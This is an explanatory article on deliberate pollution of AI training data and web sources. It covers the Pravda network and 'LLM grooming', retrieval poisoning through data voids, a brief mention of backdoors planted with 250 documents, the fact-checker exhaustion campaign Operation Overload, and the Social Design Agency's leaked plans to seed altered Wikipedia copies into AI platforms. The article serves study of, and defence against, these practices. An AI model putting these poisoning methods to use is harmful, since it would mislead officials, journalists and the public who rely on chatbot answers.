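# Deliberate pollution of AI training data and other shared sources of knowledge

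## Background: shared sources and the two ways AI systems use the web

Data pollution is the deliberate publication of false, slanted or useless material so that it enters sources many people share. Those sources and the services that check them make up knowledge infrastructure, which institutions rely on to establish facts they cannot establish themselves. A newspaper journalist looks up a dead politician's birthplace in Wikipedia. A lawyer gives a court an archived copy of a company's web page as evidence of what the company promised in 2019. A broadcaster reads a fact-checker's verdict before airing a rumour, a health ministry cites journal articles in a guideline, and a police press officer searches online for an unfamiliar place name. Increasingly, people in such jobs ask an AI chatbot instead, and its answer may draw on all the other sources.

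Official bodies do not always check what AI systems give them. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists three cases between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside researchers counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found at least six invented sources among its 67 academic citations. A White House health report cited studies that did not exist, and dozens of its footnotes carried a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations. These cases are evidence of carelessness, and of how easily a chatbot's output can end up in a government document. Nothing suggests that anyone planted these references.

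### Information operations and epistemic security

An information operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or which sources it trusts, often with the sponsor hidden. Such efforts reached search engines well before they reached chatbots. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that almost nobody had searched for before. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people posting on Twitter and Reddit then tied the town, and soon the gunman's name, to "Antifa", the loose anti-fascist protest movement. Within hours, without anyone breaking into a computer system, the association appeared on the first page of search results and in the search box's automatic suggestions, and reporters were asking about it. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut the headline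 off before the attribution.

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) called a society "epistemically secure" if it can reliably fend off threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. This definition focuses on those processes rather than on individual false statements. They grouped "adversaries and blunderers" together because a careless official and a hostile one can damage the same process. They recommended stronger deterrents to spreading fabricated information, and warned against addressing each threat with its own narrow fix, because the fixes interact.

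Later work used the language of supply chains. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes workshops in which 30 experts mapped four imagined crises, including one in which a legal system fails because digital records are corrupt and nobody can verify evidence. Seger concludes that governments should treat information systems as critical infrastructure. Exercises like these show which failures experts find plausible, but not how often the failures happen or what an attacker would have to spend to cause one.

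### Pretraining and retrieval

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. (Strictly, most models work with fragments of words.) Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the model's internal numbers, its weights, through practice at predicting text from a huge collection. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the words of a text. Pretraining searches for weights that make

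$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

as large as possible across the whole collection. The result contains no separate list of facts. If thousands of pages put "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is", the weights come to give "Canberra" a high probability in that position, and that pattern is all the model's knowledge of the matter amounts to. Engineers call the product of this stage a base model. Instruction tuning, a later round of training on example conversations, turns it into an assistant.

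Much of the text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit regularly adds to. Its November 2026 release alone contains 2.2 billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* describes an almost entirely automated crawling process that favours domains that many other sites link to and skews strongly towards English. Because the archive is deliberately uncurated, developers train on filtered versions of it. According to the Mozilla study, as quoted by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used such versions.

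Most current chatbots also look things up. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, set out the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the web for documents that match the user's question and appends them to the prompt, and the model composes its answer from them. With $q$ for the question and $d$ for the retrieved documents, the model now works with

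$$p_\theta(w_t \mid d, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Planted text can therefore alter the model's parameters $\theta$ if the model is trained on it, or appear in the retrieved text $d$ if a search returns it.

Data poisoning is data pollution aimed at $\theta$. Somebody adds material to the text a developer will train on so that the finished model behaves differently. If the developer collects text from the open web, the poisoner doesn't need access to the developer's computers. Retrieval pollution is aimed at $d$. Miller (2026) calls it "RAG poisoning" in *AI Manipulation* and stresses that it works on the live web and leaves the model itself unchanged.

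### One false claim, carried both ways

Suppose a newly built website carries the false claim that the water authority in Ostrey, an imaginary port town, hid a cholera outbreak in 2019. A ministry official preparing a briefing asks a chatbot about Ostrey's water.

If the chatbot searches the web, the claim can appear in an answer once a search engine has indexed the page and ranks it high enough for the software to fetch it. Few pages compete on so obscure a topic. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Bruce Schneier quotes a BBC journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that named its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, so short a delay suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching, because no developer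 collects a page, filters it, trains on it and releases the resulting model within a day.

The route through training is slower and can fail at more points. Common Crawl fetched pages between 6 and 19 November 2025 and released them on 23 November (*November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). They included 636 million addresses it had never visited before, so the Ostrey page could be in a public archive within weeks. But a crawler that favours well-linked domains may skip a new site, a filter may discard the page, and a developer may use another month's crawl. Even if the page reaches the training data, training and releasing a model usually adds months. The poison rate, meaning the share of training text that an attacker planted, would also be tiny, at one page among the 2.29 billion in that crawl. The model might retain nothing from the page that would show up in its answers.

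Correction runs the other way, easier for retrieval and harder for training. If the Ostrey page comes down, or the water authority publishes a clear rebuttal that ranks above it, or the chatbot's provider blocks the site, the next search can produce a different answer. Blocking has limits when the same story sits on many sites. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that some chatbots had stopped citing one Russian network's domains by May 2025 and yet repeated the same narratives from other propaganda sites. (Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells AI developers a product against it.)

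Taking the page down does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a model may keep producing someone's phone number after that person has withdrawn it from the web. Researchers are working on ways to edit single items out of a trained model. To remove the page's influence thoroughly, a provider would have to delete it from the training data and train again, but nobody retrains a model to fix its answers about one town's water supply. A provider can instead have the chatbot search before it answers, and hope that a good page in the retrieved text $d$ outweighs a bad pattern in the weights $\theta$.

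To an official reading a chatbot's answer, training and retrieval can look the same. A link in the answer suggests retrieval, though chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support what they have written. An investigator with access to the model can test for retrieval by switching search off and asking again. Press coverage often skips the distinction, even though it determines who could fix the problem and how fast. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* placed the pollution in the training data, while the NewsGuard passage it quoted referred to "retrieved data".

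### Backdoors, data voids and "LLM grooming"

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. In 2025, Anthropic and British research partners showed that 250 planted documents could install one.

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so unreliable ones dominate search results. In the standard account, Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. One new website with modest search optimisation could reach the first page of results about it. On Bing, where Golebiewski worked, users went to a second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries.

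They also explain that deleting bad pages does not close a void, because new bad pages rise when there are no good ones to take their place. Filling the void with good pages helps, but only for that search phrase. After news coverage diversified the results for one racist phrase, white nationalists moved to a different phrase and built up pages around it.

The idea also applies to chatbots that search the web. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's defence command denied that any such instructor existed. Sadeghi writes that the name appeared almost nowhere else online, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

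"LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) is the newest of these terms. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which the American Sunlight Project, an American nonprofit, published on 26 February 2025 about the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The nonprofit used the phrase for placing content online in bulk so that language models, or software built on them, become more likely to reproduce a chosen narrative. It compared the practice with search engine optimisation, which aims to make pages rank well, but said that grooming differs in its malign intent. It also called grooming similar to data poisoning but much more covert.

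The term "LLM grooming" has never had a precise meaning. The original definition covered both routes, since it included search crawlers as well as the scraping that feeds training sets. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) treats it as another name for AI poisoning. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, classes it as a form of data poisoning. The audit considers both grooming and data voids as explanations for why chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites, and favours data voids.

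A void is a condition of the web that people can exploit for deliberate grooming, so the two explanations can both apply to the same citation. Someone who wanted chatbots to cite a page would do well to choose a topic that no reliable source had covered, and the audit itself acknowledges that some voids may be artificial. Tracing a citation to a void explains how the page came to be cited, but determining whether anyone put it there for a machine to find requires evidence about the people who published it.

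### Steering, degrading and discrediting

A polluter might want any of three results, and each needs its own test.

Steering means making a model state a claim the attacker has chosen, such as the cholera story. It has worked if people who ask ordinary questions get the claim, presented as true, more often than they would have without the planted material. An answer that mentions a false claim only to reject it is a failure for the attacker, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes an earlier NewsGuard audit for mixing such answers with real repetitions. It is harder to show that the planted material made the claim more frequent, because a model may also produce a falsehood by guessing or pick it up from a source that no attacker planted. Few people outside the developers can test the same model with and without the suspect pages.

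Degrading a model means making it worse in general, and the attacker does not care which errors appear. The evidence would be that a model trained on polluted data scores lower across many tasks, including tasks unrelated to the planted text, than an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. One absurd answer about hot dogs does not show that a model has been degraded.

An attacker who discredits a source tries to make courts, newsrooms or the public stop relying on it, and can succeed without changing the source. Seger recalls that in 2019 false rumours about the British lender Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp, helped by a real fall in its share price, and customers withdrew money even though the bank was solvent throughout. A chatbot could lose its users in the same way. According to the audit in the *Misinformation Review*, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, and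 alarm about disinformation can itself lower trust in the media. A polluter could therefore benefit from news reports that its pages had reached a model, even if none had.

Evidence for one aim is not evidence for another, and can even count against it. Steering works best when users keep trusting the model and nobody notices the planted claim, whereas discrediting requires people to notice. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger shows that planted text can disrupt the model in that condition. It does not show that planted text can make the model assert a false history of Ostrey, or that the model's ordinary answers have got worse. A poll showing that trust in chatbots has fallen is not evidence that any model's weights have changed. A count of propaganda pages in Common Crawl shows only that the pages were available to collect. This is evidence of exposure,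 which comes before all three aims.

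## How encyclopedias, fact-checkers and research sources are polluted

Propaganda pages can do harm before any AI developer collects them, because encyclopedia editors, journalists and researchers read the web too. A polluter can exploit the work of these honest people by getting a trusted site to cite planted material, using up fact-checkers' time, or setting up an institution under false pretenses.

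### Borrowed credibility

The Pravda network mostly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. A reader who distrusts the Russian state broadcaster RT may not recognise one of the network's sites, and a Wikipedia footnote makes such a site look more respectable. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's DFRLab reported on these citations in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Its partner, the Finnish company CheckFirst, queried Wikipedia's public data interface and found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions.

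Nearly four-fifths of the links were in two editions, Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580). English Wikipedia had 133, French 28 and German 19. Links were added much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. DFRLab found peaks in October 2022, May and July 2023, and September 2024 on Russian Wikipedia, and in December 2022, September 2023 and January 2024 on Ukrainian Wikipedia.

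It is less clear who added the links. DFRLab calls the pattern strategic and takes the overlap between biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination. Ordinary editing could explain much of it. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and they often supported biographies, regional politics or chronologies of the war, where an editor needs a source for a date or an appointment. Editors who translate an article also tend to keep its footnotes. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the articles dealt with Russian military losses and called the war an invasion, which a Kremlin operative would be unlikely to write. The network benefits even from links added in good faith. DFRLab points out that such links can also spread material from RT and Sputnik, another state outlet, despite the sanctions on them.

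Neither DFRLab nor CheckFirst reported what Wikipedia's editors did about the links. Judging by the method, the count covers only links that were in articles at the time, which would leave out any that editors had already deleted. CheckFirst put its data online, so editors have a list to work through. In *“Pravda” Network*, CheckFirst also called on the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to take its own measures.

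X lets users attach explanations, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. CheckFirst found 153 notes from late 2023 to early 2025 that linked to sites in the Pravda network. Some used the links to defend pro-Kremlin claims, but most used them to expose a falsehood, and about 110 offered counter-evidence. Around 25 dealt with a single hoax from February 2025, a fake E! News video claiming that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars.

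CheckFirst also compared the notes with 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com, captured between January and 7 March 2025, and concluded that Community Notes had reached only a small fraction of the network's content on X. The comparison cannot establish that, because a note can debunk a Pravda story without linking to a Pravda site, and such notes are missing from the 153.

Elsewhere on the web, writers who linked to the network usually trusted it. In *Link by link* (2025), ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and information operations, identified 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025. Its analysts then read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source, and on only 3% the writer identified it as part of an information operation. The pages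 that treated it as credible included articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes.

More than three-quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, many of which have looser editorial standards. ISD classified how each writer presented the source, which doesn't show whether the cited fact was false. About 40% of the pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in the headline, and ISD infers that the network publishes so much on those subjects that its articles are easy to find. It adds that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the writer is refuting the article, so a debunking can still raise a Pravda page in search results.

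### Exhaustion

*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024) describes a pro-Russian campaign that tries to use up fact-checkers' time by asking them to examine fakes it made itself. Operators first post a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels. It may be a short video with a broadcaster's stolen logo, or a photo of a Paris wall with anti-Ukrainian graffiti digitally added. Kremlin-aligned websites repeat it, and accounts on X then bring it to journalists' attention. Finally, a "concerned citizen" emails newsrooms to ask whether the story is true. The email links to the earlier posts, which makes the story seem to the recipient to be spreading on its own. Operators often combine fakes, for example by pairing a doctored graffiti photo with a counterfeit screenshot of Le Parisien reporting on it.

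The operators used X to target more than 800 organisations. A news report on Nordot counts around 2,400 posts aimed at newsrooms there, or about three per organisation. The researchers also gathered 221 emails from 20 organisations, the oldest from August 2023. That is about 11 per organisation, though some had not kept everything. This is a small load for any one newsroom but a large one across the profession, and it has since grown. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of its third report on the campaign, records more than 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024, which misused the identities of over 180 people and institutions.

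A fact-checker who answers such an email may be doing what the sender wants. In February 2024, a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV replied with an assessment of the claims. The sender responded respectfully and asked whether as many people as possible could see the journalist's work. Publishing a debunking exposes new readers to the story, and a verdict as mild as "partially true" gives the operators something to cite.

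Atanasova and colleagues measured the effort spent on the fakes by counting articles rather than working hours. For a sample of about 50 fakes, they found 250 articles, some by fact-checkers and some by media outlets reporting on the fact-checks. They estimated that the full collection of fakes would lead to at least two to three times as many. Some stories drew dozens of articles because organisations repeated each other's work.

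If each article took one person one working day, the 250 would have taken roughly one person's working year, or a little more, and the full collection perhaps three years, spread over many organisations in several countries. Emails that led to no article would have taken additional time. This much work matters to a small fact-checking team, but it is far from enough to stop the team from functioning. Counting articles doesn't measure the larger harm, which would be a more serious falsehood going unchecked in the meantime.

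In interviews for SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, staff at Faktograf in Croatia said they took the first few emails for genuine enquiries. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted "every wasted minute", although the emails had not disrupted his newsroom's work overall. The emails had less effect once fact-checkers across Europe had warned one another and could recognise them by their stock words ("scandal", "shock"), attached photos and text full of links.

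The operation has done poorly with the public too. According to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), X removed 73% of a sample of the operation's posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first quarter. TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%. Analysts saw no notable engagement from real users with the posts that stayed up. This is good evidence that Overload persuades few people, but it is little help in judging whether the operation exhausts fact-checkers, because they can spend an hour on a video that nobody else has watched.

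ISD advises journalists to report on the operation only if it gains a real audience or changes its methods, because news coverage can help the operators. CheckFirst co-founder Amaury Lesplingart noted in the 2024 update to *Operation Overload* that the operators had carried on after the first report exposed them and had turned to the US presidential election.

### Counterfeit institutions

Overload's operators borrow the names of real institutions, while other operations create their own institutions. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two such operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, so OpenAI's investigators could read how they described their own work.

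One Russian project, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators ran it through an invented person called Mia Clark. They used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

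A reader who checked those articles for errors might have found none, because the deception was about who was paying for them and why. Real research gives a front organisation a record that an editor or a conference organiser can look up.

OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted to reach that level. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the spread to a separate deception in Peru. The operators posed as a regional education authority and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet picked up the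 story. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators also forged leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. These results came from impersonation and forgery, so they do not show that anyone relied on the Social Research Center's articles. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit in their own reports for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against accepting their claims at face value.

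A front organisation can also fill its website with copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute claimed on its website that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and it ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI reviewed 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. Copying saves on salaries, but anyone who searches for a copied sentence can find the original. The institute's official accounts had few subscribers, and OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

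The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, mostly small or midsize, published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One had almost two million Facebook followers, but that figure is only an upper limit on how many people saw an article there. NPR, citing NBC News, adds that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages. Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

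The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles rated higher largely because editors published them to an existing readership. OpenAI has seen the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. It could not identify who ran this one, which resembled the work of a firm for hire. "Iranian" therefore refers only to where the accounts came from, and the sponsor is unknown.

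AI made both operations easier, but OpenAI found that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Iranians had gained more than speed, because a few years earlier they would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

### Overload that nobody intended

Fact-checkers' inboxes were flooded deliberately, but the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has become overloaded without anyone planning it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that researchers submitted 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five papers. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical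 limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped submissions as a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools. Each submitter may send in at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Avasthi objects that volunteers' time now limits how much science enters the record, even when someone using AI has done more of it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit, since it applies only to the submitter.

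Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and a per-author cap does not limit growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

An arXiv moderator and a fact-checker with an Overload email have much the same task. Both must assess something plausible, and this takes just as long whether the sender is a propagandist, a hurried researcher or a worried reader. When items arrive faster than people can assess them, the backlog grows, and staff can't tell from its length whether anyone caused it deliberately. Either way, decisions come late, and staff get tired and make more mistakes.

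Signs of intent show up only when someone compares many items, often from several institutions. Atanasova and colleagues recognised a campaign because 20 organisations had pooled their mail. Newsrooms had received identical messages from Gmail addresses that followed the same pattern, and the emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for Western bank holidays. OpenAI had the operators' own prompts, but an editor at the Middle East Monitor had only a pitch and a competent article, much like those a real freelancer would send.

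Misjudging intent leads to the wrong remedy. Warnings worked against Overload because the emails came from one source and resembled each other, but arXiv cannot issue a similar warning about tens of thousands of unconnected authors. A cap reduces volume whatever the motive, but it also restricts honest authors. There is no sign that anyone has tried to overload arXiv deliberately. If someone planted 300 papers, they would make up less than 1% of October's submissions, and the moderators would probably notice only a slightly longer queue.

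## Who is trying to pollute AI systems, and how their intent is known

A website full of copied propaganda looks much the same whether its owner wants readers, a higher search ranking, a renewed contract or a place in a language model's training data. Only evidence about the people responsible can show which aim they have, and that evidence can be more or less direct. A declared aim is one they announce in public. A documented aim appears in documents they wrote for colleagues or clients and did not expect outsiders to read. An inferred aim is an outsider's best explanation of their behaviour.

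Direct evidence of intent can still mislead, since people boast in public and contractors flatter their clients in private. It also doesn't show whether a plan worked. But grading the evidence is useful because the most famous suspect, the Pravda network, is the one whose aim outsiders have had to infer.

### The Pravda network

*Portal Kombat* (2024) was the first public account of the network. VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, started from one French-language site and searched for others with the same page code, the same browser-tab icon or related addresses on Russian servers. It found 193. Of these, 147 were named after Russian or Ukrainian places, and the oldest dated from 2013. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after the full-scale invasion. The last five, all called Pravda ("truth"), began publishing in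 mid-2023 in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. Researchers who write about the Pravda network usually mean these five and the many sites that followed them.

Software copied all the articles on the 193 sites from other sources and, for the Western sites, also translated them, often badly. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "the Column".

The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) identifies the builder of the sites as TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea. Archived copies of some older sites show TigerWeb's logo beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Others give an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

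TigerWeb may have been working for someone else. VIGINUM noticed that the company created very few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, and that the same lull occurred at Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. The French Pravda site had also carried Inforos articles. VIGINUM presented the existence of a client as a hypothesis and could not name one. If there is a client, outsiders do not know who decided the purpose of the sites TigerWeb built.

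Later counts of the network differ because researchers count different things. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project found 182 Pravda domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites, because many of the addresses just redirected visitors. Some sites had odd audiences, such as NATO, Emmanuel Macron and speakers of Basque. By March 2026 DFRLab put the network at more than 150 websites in over 80 languages.

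The figure that journalists repeat most often, 3.6 million articles, is a yearly rate that the American Sunlight Project projected from ten randomly chosen sites, each observed for 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The ten sites published 2,134 articles in total. Scaled up to the whole network, that is a little over 20,000 every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) instead gave the figure as the number published in 2024.

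More than half the articles in the sample came from a single Serbian-language site, so a different sample of ten sites might have produced a very different total. The nonprofit thinks its estimate is too low because the sample missed the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites together. However, the estimate applies a rate from early 2025 to 2024, when the network was smaller for much of the year. The 3.6 million articles are also not all different texts, since one item can appear on dozens of sites.

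The five sites had few readers. VIGINUM cites traffic estimates for November 2023 that range from 10,700 visits for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one, and total about 154,000. The sites had published 152,464 articles in less than three months that summer. If they kept up that pace into November, they received about three visits for every new article.

### Reasoning from the design of the sites

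The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the sites' most likely audience was automated, including search engines' crawlers. The sites published a great deal for very few readers, and they had no search function, poor formatting, and pages that scrolled unreliably. The nonprofit was more cautious about AI in particular, writing that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. It also offered two motives that involve people, both compatible with the first: to saturate the web with pro-Russian stories, and to make those stories more believable by having readers see them in several places.

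Others have since been less cautious. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab wrote that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape language models' responses. Its evidence included the English-language site's sitemap, a file that lists pages for crawlers, and the presence of about 40,000 of the site's pages in Common Crawl by November 2025.

A sitemap is weak evidence of an interest in AI, because web developers routinely supply one for search engines. TigerWeb sells search optimisation to ordinary businesses. In October 2023, VIGINUM found the French Pravda site at the top of Google's results for a narrow query about current events, but not among the first results for broad queries such as "France Ukraine". Somebody was therefore trying to influence a search engine used by people.

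The timing is also ambiguous. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, but only the German domain dates from that month, and it stayed inactive until June. Shevchenko's methods also predate ChatGPT by years. VIGINUM found that 25 of the local news sites were registered on one day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and 30 more within a few minutes in November 2018. Russia's war against Ukraine explains the turn towards Western countries at least as well as ChatGPT does, since the five new sites were aimed at countries that supported Ukraine.

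Automation would explain much of what looks strange about the network. Once the software existed, adding a country took little more than a new subdomain and another translation setting. That would explain why the sites for Guinea-Bissau and Cameroon published only three and five articles, respectively, in 48 hours, and why the Basque site had no news specific to the Basque Country. Sites this empty do nothing to flood a model or persuade a reader. Automation would explain how the operators could expand so far, but not why they wanted to.

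Volume targets could explain why the sites were built. A contractor whose client counts countries, languages and articles would build many sites and care little whether anyone could scroll through them. This explains the near-empty sites better than an intent to pollute AI systems does, but it is also an inference, because no contract or instructions for TigerWeb have been found.

Evading sanctions is another possible purpose. DFRLab lists the network's five largest sources in March 2026 as TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU has banned RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta from distributing their work there, and copies on a Pravda site get around the ban. Evading the ban would explain the choice of sources and the sites for EU countries, but not the sites for Mali, Burkina Faso and North Korea, whose governments are friendly to Russia and where EU bans do not apply.

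Some of the operators' behaviour makes sense only if they also wanted human readers. They ran accounts on Telegram, VK, X and Bluesky. Two of the Telegram channels almost never posted more than nine items an hour. That limit may be an arbitrary software setting, but it would spare subscribers from too many posts and make no difference to a crawler. From October 2023, VIGINUM also saw 304 automated X accounts share links to Pravda articles. The accounts belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign known for counterfeit news sites.

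The heavy duplication is harder to interpret. Putting the same text on dozens of sites may help it turn up in searches, but it is a poor way to get the text into training data if developers remove duplicates first, as DFRLab says Meta does. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it did not know how common it was for developers to remove duplicates. The operators may not have known either, so their use of duplication does not rule out that they were trying to get into training data.

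The design of a network's websites can suggest that its operators were not interested in AI. Glassbridge, a Chinese network that Google's threat analysts described in 2024, is a group of public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of its pages load their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so when DFRLab checked several of the archived pages, it found them empty. This would be a basic mistake if the sites were built for language models, so the firms probably designed them for human visitors or for clients who wanted a modern website.

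The closest thing to a stated aim in the Pravda case comes from an outsider, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. According to The Decoder, he told a conference there that the more diverse information is, the more it influences "the training and the future AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among people sympathetic to the Kremlin, but there is no evidence that he runs the Pravda network or speaks for those who do.

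The operators very probably wanted search engines to pick up their pages. They may plausibly have wanted to influence AI models too, but "almost certainly" is too strong. Their aims may also have changed. Since early 2025, newspapers around the world have reported that chatbots repeat Pravda stories, and the operators very likely know about these reports. They may now be trying to influence chatbots deliberately, having first done so by accident, and their websites would look the same either way.

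### The Social Design Agency's plans for 2026

The evidence is much more direct for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin disinformation. In 2024 the US Justice Department named it among the companies behind Doppelgänger. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a new leak of internal reports and screenshots from a workplace platform used by both the agency's staff and officials of Russia's presidential administration. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* also draws on the leak.

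The fullest account of the agency's plans for AI is Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published in June 2026. It is based on 73 files dated between May 2023 and April 2026. The most important is a planning paper for 2026. An English translation appears in *Projects 2026*, on a blog published under the name of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

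The paper lists eight projects. Two are "self-populating knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia, which are in effect altered copies of Wikipedia. The German one had servers running and a database of over 200,000 pages. Each month, staff were to edit 100 articles, make 100 images for them and carry out 200 promotions in search engines. The last target was "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with the figure 500 beside it. The Armenian project had the same targets and a database of over 50,000 pages.

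These numbers have changed in retelling. Baker and Bengani describe the target as six AI platforms a month and leave out the 500. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* gives the goal as more than 50,000 websites instead of 50,000 pages. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which summarises a report by the German news portal T-Online, says the agency edits about 500 articles a month by hand, five times the number in the plan.

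At 100 edits a month, the agency would alter 1,200 articles in a year, or 0.6% of the 200,000 pages in the German database. The propaganda would be in those articles, and the rest would presumably be there to make the site look like an encyclopedia. The unaltered pages are easy to obtain because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy them.

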